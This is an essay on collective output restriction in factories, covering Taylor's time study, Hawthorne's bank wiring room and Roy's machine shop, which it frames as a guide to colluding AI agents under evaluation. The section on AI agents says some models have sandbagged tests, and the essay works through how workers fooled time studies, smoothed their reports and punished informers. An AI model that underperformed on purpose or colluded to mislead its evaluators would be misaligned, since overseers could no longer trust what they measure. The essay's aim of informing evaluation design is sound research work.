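# Collective output restriction in factories and what it implies for colluding AI agents

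## Piece rates, time study and why workers hid what they could do

Output restriction means deliberately producing less than one can. The best-known cases come from factories of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where groups of workers kept to a shared limit on daily output and hid from management how much more they could do. The practice was most developed under piece rates, which pay workers per unit produced, rather than time rates, which pay per hour or day. This seems odd at first, since workers on a piece rate earn more when they produce more.

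Employers turned to piece rates because effort is hard to observe. An employer can watch the worker and pay for time, or count the output and use the count as a proxy for effort (St. John 2025, *The Problem of Worker Effort in British Industry 1850*). According to IZA World of Labor's *The rise and fall of piecework*, piece rates and time rates dominated manufacturing pay from the eighteenth century until the last third of the twentieth, though piecework is now rare in advanced economies.

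### How a time study set a rate

In many factories, a rate setter, an engineer or department that workers called the time-study man, decided how much to pay for each piece. The rate setter did time studies, which meant timing a worker on a job to set the piece rate or the expected output.

Frederick Taylor, an American engineer and the chief advocate of what he called scientific management, described time study in *Shop Management* (1911). He told the observer to divide a job into its smallest elements. For a man moving earth with a wheelbarrow, these included filling the barrow, lifting the handles, wheeling it full, dumping it and returning. The observer timed each element with a stopwatch, repeated this on several men, averaged the results and added an allowance for rest and unavoidable delay, which took about 27 percent of the time in the wheelbarrow example.

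The piece rate is the intended daily pay divided by the number of pieces a worker can make in a day, according to the time study. Suppose management intends a job to pay about $8 for an eight-hour day. If the study allows eight minutes a piece, a worker can make 60 pieces a day and the rate is 13.3 cents. If it allows six minutes, a worker can make 80 pieces and the rate is 10 cents, a quarter less.

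The worker had a good deal of control over those two minutes, because an engineer could see only how fast he was working, not how fast he could work. Taylor knew this, and advised timing only "first-class men", at their best, and paying them extra for it. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) recounts putting two strong labourers on double wages for a series of trials and warning them that he would discharge either man at the first attempt to deceive him. Breaking the work into elements also helped, because an observer with times for fifty or sixty small shovel movements could work out the time for thousands of jobs he had never watched. But he still had to get each of those times by watching somebody work.

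Workers could also be timed without being told. Sanford Thompson, an engineer who worked with Taylor, built a "watch book", a leather case that looked like a pocket notebook and hid up to three stopwatches in its cover. Taylor disliked spying as a general policy, but thought the device useful where an open study "would only result in a row".

Workers doubted that the stopwatch removed the guesswork. Joiner and Kennedy (1942), in *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining*, collected their objections for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose agents had visited 66 plants. Workers pointed out that the allowances for fatigue and delay were arbitrary, and that the time-study man adjusted every reading by his own judgement of whether the worker was slow, fast or average. This adjustment was supposed to correct for dawdling, but it could only do so if the time-study man recognised it, and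 a skilled worker who knew the job better than he did could make a slow pace look like a hard one.

### Rate cuts and "soldiering"

In a rate cut, an employer lowers the pay per piece after workers earn more than management expected. Joiner and Kennedy describe two ways this happened. In one, average earnings on a job rose above what similar work paid in the surrounding labour market, and the employer reduced the rate to bring them back. In the other, the employer timed the job again and cut the rate if the new study showed that people could produce more. Either way, workers ended up working harder and producing more for the same money.

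It was not always clear what counted as a rate cut. Workers accepted that a new machine or a changed process justified a new rate. But they also invented shortcuts, which earned them more until the next time study, when rate-setters treated the shortcut as a change in the process.

Taylor called the workers' response soldiering and distinguished two kinds. Natural soldiering is the ordinary inclination to take things easy. Systematic soldiering comes from workers' reasoning about their own interests, and most of it, Taylor wrote in a passage dating from 1903, had "the deliberate object of keeping their employers ignorant" of how fast the work could go. He explained that practically every employer has in mind a maximum that a given class of worker ought to earn in a day. Workers soon find out this figure, and they learn that an employer who is convinced they can do more will sooner or later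 make them do it for little or no extra pay. But the employer will rarely take drastic steps on suspicion alone; he wants a record of the job done faster. Each worker therefore has an interest in nobody setting such a record, and older workers teach this to younger ones.

Taylor had seen output restriction as both a worker and a boss. He joined the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company in 1878 as a day labourer, later ran a lathe, and then became gang boss. By his account in the *Principles*, the men had agreed on a pace for each job, about a third of a good day's work, and told every newcomer how much to produce. When he tried to raise output, he discharged men, brought in and trained inexperienced ones, and cut the piece rate. The men put pressure on anyone who speeded up, and damaged their machines so they could blame the foreman for overdriving them. After about three years, output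 had risen substantially and in many cases doubled. When friends in the shop asked whether he would advise them, for their own good, to turn out more work, Taylor told them that in their place he would resist just as they did, because the piecework system would let them earn no more than before.

Taylor's account calls for caution because he was promoting a remedy, and his "third of a good day's work" rests on his own idea of a good day. The doubled output is better evidence that the men had been holding back. His admission about what he would do in their place is hard to reconcile with his repeated claim, elsewhere in the same book, that soldiering was the greatest evil afflicting working people. Evidence from Britain also supports him. St. John (1998), in *A Study of the Problem of Work Effort in British Industry*, found that limits on output were widespread there between 1850 and 1920,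 among unorganised workers as well as union members, and that cuts in piece prices undermined the incentive to work harder. He also found motives missing from Taylor's account of the rate cut: some workers feared that higher productivity would eliminate jobs, some did not want to sacrifice quality, and some wanted to protect the customary ranking of wages from competition between individuals.

Other pay schemes reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Under the Towne-Halsey plan, management recorded the quickest time in which a job had been done, then paid workers who beat it a premium, typically a third of the wages saved. Taylor imagined two men on 20 cents an hour, Smart and Honest, each given a new job that could be done in one hour. Smart takes four hours and Honest takes an hour and a half. When both later do the job in one hour, Smart earns 40 cents and Honest a little over 23. Employers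 had less reason to cut rates because they kept most of the saving, but workers could still earn more later by doing a new job slowly at first.

### When holding back pays

In the $8 job, for example, management sets the rate so that the output seen in the time study earns $8 a day. If a worker works at a pace of 60 pieces a day during the study, the rate is 13.3 cents a piece, and the worker can later earn $10 a day by making 75. If the pace during the study is 80, the rate is 10 cents, and 75 pieces earn $7.50. Working at the slower pace during the study therefore earns the worker an extra $2.50 a day for as long as the rate lasts.

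Suppose the rate is 13.3 cents and one worker makes 100 pieces in a day, earning $13.33. Management takes 100 pieces as the new standard and cuts the rate to 8 cents, so that the standard output is again worth $8. Everyone else, still making 75 pieces a day, now earns $6.

Is the fast day worth it to the person who has it? Let g be the gain from that one day, p the chance that it brings on a cut, and L the loss on every day after the cut. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a worker gives to the next day's money compared with today's. It is low for someone impatient and also for someone who expects to leave the job soon. If the cut comes, the loss counts as δL tomorrow, δ²L the day after, and so on, which adds up to δL/(1 − δ). Holding back is the better choice when

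g < δpL / (1 − δ)

In the example, g is $3.33 ($13.33 minus $10) and L is $4 ($10 minus $6). If a cut is certain (p = 1), δ must exceed about 0.45 for holding back to be worthwhile. The fast day makes sense only if a worker values tomorrow's dollar at less than about 45 cents today.

The condition is easy to meet even when cuts are unlikely. With a 5 percent chance of a cut, the expected loss is 20 cents a day, which adds up to more than the $3.33 gain for anyone who expects to stay another seventeen working days and does not discount future earnings. This arithmetic also ignores the effort of making the 25 extra pieces, which makes the true gain smaller and strengthens the case for stopping at 75.

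So far this concerns one worker. But the rate belongs to the job, and everyone on the job shares it. With ten people on it, one fast day brings one of them $3.33 and costs the other nine $36 a day from then on. None of that $36 appears in the fast worker's own calculation. Somebody who is leaving on Friday has no future days on the job to lose, so for that person δ is zero and the condition fails. The other nine then have a reason to change the sum themselves. If they can impose a penalty worth k to the person who suffers it, holding back pays whenever

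g < k + δpL / (1 − δ)

and on the last day k alone must exceed $3.33. Ridicule may be enough, or a refusal to help with a difficult job. A boy caddy whom Taylor overheard promised a newcomer a beating. Punishing takes some trouble, and each worker might prefer to leave it to another, but the trouble is usually small beside a loss of $4 a day.

The same applies during the time study. A worker who shows the engineer 80 pieces sets a 10-cent rate for everybody. The group therefore had an interest in how each member worked while being timed, and in a shared ceiling on output like the one the sociologist Donald Roy later recorded from inside a machine shop.

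### The ratchet effect and the problem of promises

Good performance tends to raise future demands, which gives the performer a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It also applies beyond piecework, for instance to a factory manager in a planned economy whose target goes up after a good year. Martin Weitzman analysed the trade-off between reward for good performance now and harder targets later in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980).

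Weitzman took the rule for revising targets as given, which left open whether a better pay scheme could avoid the problem. Gibbons (1987), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, showed that no scheme, piece rate or otherwise, can induce the worker not to restrict output when three conditions hold. The conditions are that the firm does not know something relevant, such as how long the job really needs (hidden information), that it cannot see how hard the worker is trying (hidden action), and that neither the firm nor the worker can commit to future behaviour.

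The $8 job helps show why the worker's promises matter as well as the firm's. Suppose management tries to get workers to reveal how much they can produce by offering a bonus for making 100 pieces on the first day. The bonus has to make up for the lower rate that will follow, which means covering $4 a day for as long as the job lasts. But then somebody who finds the job hard can get through one exhausting day, take the money and quit. Management can therefore afford the bonus only if the worker is bound to stay, and the worker needs it unless management is bound to keep the rate.

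It is hard to hold management to a piece rate. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) notes that even a firm that never cuts a published rate can put new workers on the job at a lower one, move the old workers to other jobs or reclassify the job. Some bonus plans measured output in units such as the "manit" or the "B-hour" instead of pieces, and workers told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that such formulas made it easy to hide a cut. Promises that workers could not check did little to reassure them, so some firms openly guaranteed their rates for the life of a job.

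Competition can also weaken the ratchet effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory labour market without competition, but these nearly disappeared when competition was introduced, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. The Gibbons result therefore applies to a worker and a firm that cannot easily replace each other.

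### An experiment with envelopes

Output restriction is difficult to measure in a real workplace because the observer, like the rate setter, does not know what people could have produced. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of targets for managers and executives, uses a dynamic model to show that earlier statistical tests could indicate a ratchet effect where none existed.

Cardella and Depew dealt with this by first measuring how much people produce when they have no reason to hide how fast they can work. They recruited participants at Texas Tech University to stuff and seal fundraising letters for the alumni association in two ten-minute periods. Up to seven people worked in a room, separated by screens so they couldn't see each other's pace, and the experimenter counted the finished letters in private. In the baseline condition, everyone earned 20 cents a letter in both periods.

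In the other conditions, the rate for the second period could fall to 10 cents. The researchers set the threshold at 29 letters, which about three quarters of the baseline group had passed, and told participants the rule before they started.

| Condition | Participants | When the rate fell to 10 cents | Average letters, first period | Share making 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42 | Never | 34.6 | 24% |
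| Judged singly | 45 | If the participant passed 29 | 29.4 | 71% |
| Judged as a group | 42 | For all seven, if four or more passed 29 | 33.5 | 29% |
| Judged as a group, with talk | 49 | Same group rule, after three minutes' private discussion | 31.7 | 53% |

Participants whom the researchers judged individually held back, and 36 percent of them finished exactly 28 or 29 letters, compared with 2 percent in the baseline. Those judged as a group, without talking to each other, worked at nearly full speed, with no statistically significant difference from the baseline.

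The condition derived above explains this if p is the amount by which a worker's *own* fast period raises the chance of a cut. An average participant gained about $1.12 by working at full speed in the first period, and a cut cost them about $4.47 in the second. When participants were judged individually, p was 1 and holding back clearly paid. When they were judged as a group, one person's speed mattered only if exactly three of the other six passed 29. If the others worked as the baseline group did, the chance of that was about 12 percent, so the expected loss was about 53 cents, less than the gain. If everyone else held back, one fast worker in seven did not trigger the cut, so each participant still did better by working at full speed and leaving the restraint to others.

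Three minutes of talk brought back much of the restriction, even though it didn't change anyone's pay and the screens prevented participants from finding out afterwards who had stuck to an understanding. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for participants judged individually. The fall in average output was only marginally significant, but the rise in the share stopping at 29 or below was clear. The researchers did not record the conversations, so we don't know whether people made promises or just came to understand the rule better.

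Participants who concealed their ability in the first period were also somewhat less able in the second. Those judged individually averaged 39.8 letters in the second period, against 44.6 in the baseline. Some of them were on the lower rate, which could also have reduced their output, so the researchers ran an extra condition in which everyone's rate dropped to 10 cents regardless of output. That group still averaged 43.6. Most of the gap therefore came from lost practice, and Cardella and Depew estimated the loss at 9 percent or more.

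Some differences between a factory and this room made restriction harder in the factory, and others made it easier. The researchers announced the ceiling and made the cut certain, whereas workers had to infer both from experience. On the other hand, Taylor's employers needed only one good record to act, so a single fast worker could bring on a cut, and factory workers could watch each other all day and punish whoever broke the ceiling.

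### The question for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser. Its evaluator is the person, test, scoring program or other model that measures its ability or conduct. Sandbagging is strategic underperformance by an AI system on a test of its abilities, and some models have already done it. An evaluator is in a position similar to the rate setter's, with only the visible performance to go by. The question is which parts of the factory record apply to groups of monitored AI agents, and what follows for the design of evaluations.

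## The Bank Wiring Room at Hawthorne, 1931–1932

Unlike anyone in the envelope experiment, the fourteen men who worked in one room at the Hawthorne plant in Chicago could punish a fast worker, and they did. An observer sat with them for six and a half months and recorded how they did it.

The plant, which employed 29,000 people in 1927, belonged to Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system. Researchers had been studying output there since 1924, first the effects of lighting, then those of rest pauses, hours and pay. Fritz Roethlisberger of the Harvard Business School and William Dickson of Western Electric gave the authoritative account in *Management and the Worker* (1939). According to Brannigan and Zwerman's *The Real "Hawthorne Effect"*, senior executives at Hawthorne almost suppressed the book because they were alarmed by its claim that managers could hardly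 control output in the bank wiring shop.

*The Hawthorne Experiments* (Franke and Kaul, 1978) traces the bank wiring study to interviews early in 1931, which gave the first signs that groups of employees were holding down output. Interviews could show only what people said about their work, so the researchers moved a working group into a separate room to observe it. In most of the earlier studies, researchers had changed something and measured the result, but here they made no deliberate changes once the group had settled in.

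### The men and their pay

*Management and the Worker の概要*, 倉田's Japanese digest of the book, describes the arrangements. Nine of the men were wiremen, who connected the terminals on banks of telephone switching equipment. Three soldermen soldered the connections, and two inspectors checked them. The wiremen usually set the pace, since the others could work only on what reached them, but the soldermen and inspectors could slow the wiremen down by refusing to keep up. The study lasted from November 1931 until May 1932, when the work ran out.

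The men worked under a group piece rate. The company credited the room with a sum for each finished unit, and the week's total, E, paid everyone. Each man also had a guaranteed hourly rate, r, which depended largely on his efficiency. Multiplying each man's rate by his hours, h, and adding up the results gave a total, W. Whatever the room earned above W went to the men as an equal percentage on top of their hourly pay, so that each man received

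pay = rh × (1 + (E − W)/W) = rh × E/W

If one of the nine wiremen produced a fifth more while the other eight stayed where they were, and the soldermen and inspectors kept up, the room's output would rise by about 2 percent. Everyone's pay, including the fast man's, would rise by the same 2 percent. A higher hourly rate for all fourteen men would not raise their pay unless output rose too, and a higher rate for only a few would reduce the others' pay.

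Management expected the plan to make the men police each other, because a slow worker drew a full share of what the others earned. The men did, but they also acted against anyone who worked too fast.

### How they kept output level

According to Roethlisberger and Dickson, the men considered two finished units a proper day's work for a wireman, which meant between 6,000 and 6,600 connections, depending on the type of equipment. The company's target was about 7,300, and nobody in authority had set the lower figure.

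The wiremen could have produced more, and most of them said so. The observer saw all of them stop work before the end of the shift, often long before, and fill in the time until they could leave. The men with the highest output generally stopped first, and their morning and afternoon output differed most. The men's scores on ability tests showed no relation to their output. The faster men also did better work, so the limit on output was probably not meant to protect quality, one of the motives St. John found in Britain.

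Each wireman told the group chief, the lowest-ranking supervisor, how much he had done that day. The observer kept his own count, which often differed from what the men reported. A man would report more than he had made on some days and less on others. For instance, a wireman who made 6,800 connections on Monday and 6,200 on Tuesday could report 6,500 for both. This hid the good day, which management might ask him to repeat, and the bad day, which he would have to explain.

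The men could also adjust their recorded efficiency by claiming lost time. The company measured efficiency as output divided by working hours, excluding time lost to causes outside the worker's control. Suppose a man made 6,400 connections in eight hours, an average of 800 an hour. If he claimed that a shortage of material had cost him an hour, his recorded average became 914. Most of the wiremen made such claims, and 倉田 reports that the researchers found little justification for them. Some stoppages were shorter than the men claimed, and some had never happened. In other cases, the men had caused the stoppage themselves or could have made up the time by working a little harder.

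They also traded jobs and helped each other, against an unwritten rule that each wireman should stay at his own equipment. Management thought helping wasted time. The men knew that it did not have to, and some evidence suggested that they worked less efficiently when their chiefs refused to let them help each other.

### Rate busters, chiselers and squealers

Roethlisberger and Dickson summed up the men's code in four rules. A man should not turn out too much work, which made him a "rate buster", or too little, which made him a "chiseler". He should not tell a superior anything that would harm a workmate, which made him a "squealer". He also should not keep his distance or be officious, so an inspector, for example, was not supposed to act like one. A man's standing in the group depended largely on how well he kept these rules.

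The group pay plan explains the rule against chiselers, who cost the others money. It makes the rule against rate busters harder to understand, because a fast worker earned money for everyone else. The men who enforced that rule must either have expected to lose more later or have cared about something besides the week's pay.

The rule against squealing protected the other arrangements. Everyone in the room could see others finish early and hear their excuses for lost time, so anyone could have told the foreman. A single informer, like a single fast worker, could show management that the group was restricting output.

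The men enforced the rules mostly with sarcasm, ridicule and name-calling. They also used "binging", a hard blow on the upper arm, and excluded men who would not conform. The men they punished had to keep working beside them.

The group chief was supposed to enforce management's rules, but the men regarded him as one of themselves, and he wanted to keep their goodwill. Like the section chief above him, he drew his pay from the room's earnings. He knew about the restriction and did not report it. The section chief also took the men's side, and they argued openly with him. When the assistant foreman or the foreman came in, the men stopped talking and worked briskly. The foreman therefore saw a busy room and read records that the men had smoothed, so he knew little of what went on there. Staff in other plants went further and helped operators get round the rules.

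One inspector went along with the group. Another refused, and the wiremen tried to get him transferred by piling excessive work on him. Here too they used the lost-time claims that the pay plan allowed, since a wireman could blame a delay on slow inspection. They had no need to use such claims against the group chief or the cooperative inspector.

### The observer and the unnamed fear

Hawthorne is best known for the "Hawthorne effect", the idea that people change their behaviour, usually by working harder, when they know that researchers are studying them. As Brannigan and Zwerman point out, the effect had no consequence in the bank wiring room. The men finished early and claimed to have lost working time when they had not, in front of an observer who was there to record it. Franke and Kaul note that an observer's presence is a change in working conditions, so the men might have behaved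 somewhat differently without him. But it is hard to see why his presence would have made them restrict their output more.

The men did change their behaviour around the foreman, most likely because he could act on what he saw. The observer had no authority over them and no part in setting their pay.

When the researchers asked why they held back, few of the men could say exactly what they feared. They thought that if output rose too far, the company might cut the rate or raise the target, somebody might lose his job, or the slower men might get into trouble. Roethlisberger and Dickson emphasized that none of these wiremen had had his own rate cut or target raised.

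### Sentiment or calculation

The researchers concluded that the men restricted output chiefly because of group sentiment. In their view, the men's informal organisation kept members in line and outsiders from interfering, and a man restricted his output to belong, even if he earned less. They saw resistance to management as a by-product that nobody had consciously planned, and partly blamed management's "logic" of efficiency, which ignored workers' feelings. Time study and incentive pay applied only to the shop floor, while office staff had fixed weekly salaries, paid holidays and more freedom to talk and move about.

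They thought the men's fear of losing their jobs in the Depression was part of the explanation, especially from early 1932. But output figures from before the slump looked much the same, and researchers had found similar restriction at Hawthorne in 1929, when the company was at its busiest. This is good evidence that the Depression did not start the practice. It is weaker evidence against fear of rate cuts as a cause, because workers had reason to fear those in good years too.

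Critics have argued that the authors gave too little weight to money. Alex Carey wrote in 1967 that the Hawthorne evidence was consistent with financial reward being the main influence on behaviour at work. Brannigan and Zwerman object that Carey drew only on an earlier experiment, in which five women assembled telephone relays, and ignored most of the research. The historian Richard Gillespie argued in a 1991 book that Harvard professors and company managers both had an interest in playing down workers' economic motives and the workers' understanding of their own situation.

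Another Hawthorne experiment gives the critics some support. Five relay assemblers had been paid according to the output of a large group. For nine weeks, the researchers based their pay on the output of the five alone. Franke and Kaul give their average hourly output as 1,634 components before the change, 1,840 during it and 1,531 after the old system returned. Roethlisberger and Dickson discounted the rise, partly because output did not keep rising during the nine weeks and partly because the women may have wanted to show that they could match the first relay group. Both points are fair, but output still rose by 12.6 percent when each woman's effort counted for more in her own pay.

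The first relay group complicates the argument about the Depression. Franke and Kaul analysed almost five years of its records and found that hourly output was higher after the slump began. Fear for one's job can evidently raise output as well as lower it. But the group was small and closely supervised, and management had already replaced two of its five members after they failed to respond to requests for more output.

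The pay plan alone largely explains why restriction was sensible in the bank wiring room. A wireman who made a fifth more connections gained about 2 percent in pay, so even a slight chance of a rate cut or a layoff was a good reason to stop at two units. He did not have to know which of the two was coming. The vagueness of the men's fears is therefore only weak evidence that they were not calculating. Their lack of personal experience is weak evidence too, since they could learn from what had happened to other people. Joiner and Kennedy attributed much of incentive pay's bad reputation among workers to past rate cutting and speed-up.

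Calculated self-interest explains less well why the men disliked an inspector who took his role seriously, or why they helped each other when it earned them nothing extra. These feelings also made the output ceiling easy to enforce, because ridicule hurts only when it comes from people whose opinion matters.

### Restriction without a union

Employers often blamed output restriction on trade unions. Mathewson (1931), in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*, looked for it in workplaces without unions. He was executive director of the Chamber of Commerce in Springfield, Ohio, and not a partisan of labour. He took eleven jobs in two industrial centres, including labourer, machine operator and assembler, and lived with working families. He described each day in letters to an associate while it was fresh in his memory. Six workers sent him similar letters from other places.

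Mathewson drew on this work and on interviews with about 350 workers and 65 executives to record 223 instances of restriction in 105 establishments (summarised in Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1931). He left out plain laziness and counted only cases with a clear intent to hold back. His cases show that workers in many industries could organise restriction without a union, but he did not try to measure how common it was, and warned that "people usually find what they seek".

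Many of these workers could say exactly what they feared. When pieceworkers in one department of a large tyre plant raised their earnings to $12 a day, the company immediately cut the rate. They now believed $7 was the most it would pay and kept their earnings to that amount. In another department the limit was $9, at 10 cents a piece. "When we have built our 90 pieces, we literally quit," one worker said, and the older men warned every newcomer not to make more.

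A gang in a machine plant held back its surplus and told the inspector how much to report. One day the men got their figures wrong and reported about 5 percent too much. According to the inspector, the time-study man "came right in and cut hell out of their rates". The gang had good reason to hold back, and the practice went on for years afterwards.

Workers also restricted output under time rates, where there was no piece rate to cut. A man who inspected roller bearings found that each time he met a demand for more, another followed, and that after he reached a high figure once, his superiors expected him to keep reaching it. Several older workers could produce less because they had never produced more. This is the ratchet effect, and it gives a practical reason why the wiremen at Hawthorne kept their recorded output steady. Workers elsewhere held back so that slower colleagues would not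 lose their jobs or, on building sites, to make the work last longer. In some cases, the foreman told them to slow down.

Some executives openly defended rate cuts. One had a maximum in mind for workers' earnings, as some workers believed their employers did. He explained that if drill-press operators, who needed little training, could double their earnings, they would make as much as toolmakers, and nobody would spend years learning the toolmaker's trade.

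About 65 percent of the executives said restriction had once existed in their plants but that they had ended it or reduced it to a minimum. They usually credited a new pay system, most often a group bonus, and said they did not cut rates. Their workers, whose plants supplied much of Mathewson's case material, told him that restriction continued and that rates were cut.

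## Donald Roy's machine shop, 1944–1945

From the autumn of 1944 until August 1945, Donald Roy, a sociology student at the University of Chicago, worked as a drill operator in a machine shop near the city. He kept a daily record of his output and earnings, and made notes on what the men around him said and did. Because he was holding back output himself, he could judge the amount better than the observer at Hawthorne, who could see that the wiremen were holding back but could only guess by how much.

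Roy published the main results in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). He found that the operators restricted output every working day, and that keeping to a "bogey", a limit shared by the group, was only one of several ways they did it. Some earlier researchers had treated loafing on the job as simple inactivity. Roy used the term "quota restriction" for what the operators did on well-paid jobs, or "gravy", where they stopped at an agreed hourly earning so that management would not cut the rate. He used "goldbricking" for what they did on badly paid jobs, or "stinkers", where they gave up on the bonus, slowed down and took the guaranteed hourly pay.

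### A student at the drill

Jean-Michel Chapoulie describes Roy's background in his introduction to *Un sociologue à l'usine* (2006), a French collection of Roy's papers. Roy was the son of a barber in Spokane, Washington, and had worked in a hotel, a logging camp and a tunnel to pay for his education. By 1950, by his own count, he had held 24 jobs in 20 industries. He took the machine-shop job to support his family and did not plan to study it. He began taking notes about a month later, after Everett Hughes, who taught fieldwork at Chicago, had introduced him to participant observation, a method of studying a group by taking part in its activities.

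The company had started by making railway equipment and now worked partly for the army. Its workforce had grown from about 750 in 1939 to 4,000 in 1944. Roy's shop had just over a hundred workers, usually in two shifts. He worked from 3 p.m. to 11 p.m., when fewer supervisors were around. Unlike the workplaces Mathewson studied, the plant was unionized, and had been since 1937.

Roy knew when he stopped early and roughly what pace he could have kept up, which a time-study man could only infer. His notes also covered many months, so he could see the same men on good jobs and bad ones.

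But the output record covers only Roy's own work. He was still learning during the first months, so some of the change in his output may have come from growing skill. He could only estimate how fast he could have worked, since he rarely had a reason to find out. For the other operators, he relied on what he saw and what they told him, and men proud of beating the system may exaggerate. He liked factory workers and preferred their company to that of many academics. This probably helped him hear things that a visiting researcher would not, but it may also have made him readier to accept the workers' view of management.

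### Two clusters of earnings

The shop measured work in points. A timing department assigned each job a point value according to how difficult it thought the work was, and each point was worth a cent. Roger Martin, a writer on management, summarised the pay system and Roy's figures in Rotman Magazine (2004). A blog post that borrows Roy's title, *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (2012), reprints the summary. An operator who turned in 125 points in an hour earned $1.25. One who turned in fewer than 85 still received 85 cents. For an hour in which a man turned in q points,

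pay in cents = max(85, q)

Men in American machinery plants averaged $1.01 an hour in January 1945, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Structure in the Machinery Industries, January 1945* (1946). The guaranteed pay in Roy's shop was about 16 percent below that average, and $1.25 was about 24 percent above it. An operator who moved from a gravy job to a stinker lost about a third of his pay.

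Most of the hours fell into two narrow bands.

| Points turned in per hour | Share of hours | Pay for the hour | Kind of job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–54 | 24% | 85 cents, guaranteed | Stinker |
| 115–134 | 47% | $1.15 to $1.34 | Gravy |
| All other ranges together | 29% | 85 cents or more | Various |

If an operator worked at a steady pace on every job, his points would depend on how generous each rate was, and we would expect many hours in the middle range between 55 and 114. The gap there suggests that he changed his pace according to the rate. Output also piled up in the envelope experiment, at 28 and 29 letters, but here there are two piles, and nobody had announced the upper limit.

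According to Martin, the operators expected that if a job yielded more than about 134 points an hour, the timing department would come and lower the job's value, often sharply. He writes that Roy learned this when he turned in 150 points an hour on a gravy job and angry workmates confronted him. Within a month of joining the shop, Roy was restricting output as dutifully as everyone else.

The arithmetic is much like that of the $8 job, except that the guarantee reduces the loss from a rate cut. An operator who turns in 150 points an hour instead of 125 for one eight-hour shift gains $2. If the timing department then halves the rate, work that used to earn him 125 points an hour earns 62.5, so he falls back on the guarantee and loses $3.20 a day, instead of the $5 he would lose without it. Even if the chance of such a cut is only 5 percent, the expected loss exceeds the gain after thirteen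 working days.

Operators had reason to goldbrick even without considering the future, because their pay was the same anywhere between 35 and 85 points. An operator who could reach 80 points on a stinker by working hard earned nothing extra, and one who could just reach 95 earned only ten cents an hour more for nearly doubling an easy pace of 50. Most men thought the extra effort wasn't worth it.

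Martin says workers turned in even 35 points because anyone who produced less risked dismissal for incompetence. That may be part of the reason, but Chapoulie reports that the company dismissed very few people during the war, when workers were scarce. One man who wanted to lose his job only got a transfer to another department. The lower limit was probably the least output the foreman would tolerate without an argument.

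Working slowly on a stinker was also a way to bargain. *Back to the Shop Floor* (Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues, 2019), which compares factory studies with later research on decision-making, describes operators who held output down on poorly paid jobs to make managers retime the jobs and raise the rate. Some of these men gave up a small bonus to do so, but a man who only wanted to save effort might have done the same. Neither an observer nor the timing department could easily tell the two motives apart.

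A low rate could also cost the company more than a high one. Suppose a man can make ten pieces an hour and the rate is 8 cents. At full speed he would earn 80 cents, less than the 85-cent guarantee, so he makes five. The company still pays him 85 cents, or 17 cents a piece. At a rate of 12.5 cents, he could have earned $1.25 by making all ten.

### How much output was lost

Martin reports Roy's estimate that the two kinds of restriction together held the shop's output to about half of what it could have been. Roy's observations of idle time make this estimate more plausible. Pendleton and colleagues mention that Roy spent considerable periods away from his machine, and that some men on the night shift occasionally worked less than half their hours. A man who did this and still made his full quota must have worked at a pace worth more than $2.50 an hour.

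But a man who works hard for four hours because he can rest for the next four may not be able to keep up that pace for eight. The estimate also extrapolates from one operator's record and what he saw of others to a shop of more than a hundred people. Full output is also harder to judge on stinkers, where nobody tried to work fast, than on gravy jobs. The figure is best read as an informed insider's guess that the loss was very large. Martin attributes the whole loss to the pay system, which goes further than Roy did in his later work.

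### The contest over the time study

William Foote Whyte, a sociologist who had known Roy at Chicago, used Roy's notes to describe the shop's time studies in *Money and Motivation* (1955).

The operator had to look busy while taking longer than he needed. He could run his machine more slowly than the steel required, or add movements that he would drop once the rate was fixed. One man had a reputation for burning out a drill every few holes when the time-study man wanted more speed, and blaming the hardness of the steel. The time-study man would reduce the speed until the drills lasted and time the job at that speed. After he left, the operator would turn the speed up again.

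Older hands taught this to newcomers as part of the trade. One advised a younger operator to think ahead while he worked, so that he could add movements he would never make on an ordinary day. He also warned that time-study men expected to be fooled and set their rates low enough to allow for it, so the younger man had to fool them by more than they allowed for. When the younger man complained that he got nervous and could not think with somebody standing behind him, the older man replied that after a couple of years he would do his best thinking with someone watching.

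The older man's advice can be written as a formula. Let t be the time a piece really needs, s the extra time the operator takes as a share of t, and a the extra share that the rate setter expects. The rate setter sees t(1 + s) and corrects it for the deception he expects, so that

time allowed per piece = t(1 + s) / (1 + a)

If s equals a, the correction is exact and the operator gains nothing by deceiving the rate setter. But he cannot safely stop. Suppose a job really takes six minutes, so a good operator can make ten pieces an hour, and management wants him to earn $1 an hour at that pace. The correct rate is then 10 cents a piece. The rate setter expects operators to take a quarter longer than necessary, so he divides every reading by 1.25.

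| Extra time the operator takes | Time observed | Time allowed | Piece rate | Earnings at ten pieces an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 8 cents | 80 cents |
| A quarter | 7.5 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 cents | $1.00 |
| Three quarters | 10.5 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 14 cents | $1.40 |

An operator who works honestly while his job is being timed ends up with a stinker. At 8 cents a piece he cannot reach the guarantee, so he slows down to five or six pieces an hour. An operator who takes three quarters longer during the timing gets a gravy job. He could exceed the ceiling on it, so he limits himself to nine pieces an hour. The work and the skill are the same in both cases, but in the company's records the second man produces at least 50% more than the first.

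Like the operator, the rate setter is not free to be honest. If he takes his readings at face value while the operators add 25% to their times, he sets a rate of 12.5 cents, which is 25% too high. Some of the difference between gravy and stinkers therefore came from how well each side had guessed what the other would do, rather than from how hard the jobs were.

Production records could later have corrected these guesses, but both kinds of restriction made the records less informative. On gravy jobs the operators stopped at the quota, so the records did not show how loose the rate was. On stinkers they slowed down whether the rate was impossible or merely poor, so a rate setter who saw output of 45 points an hour could not tell whether he had set the rate too low or the men were trying to get a fair one raised.

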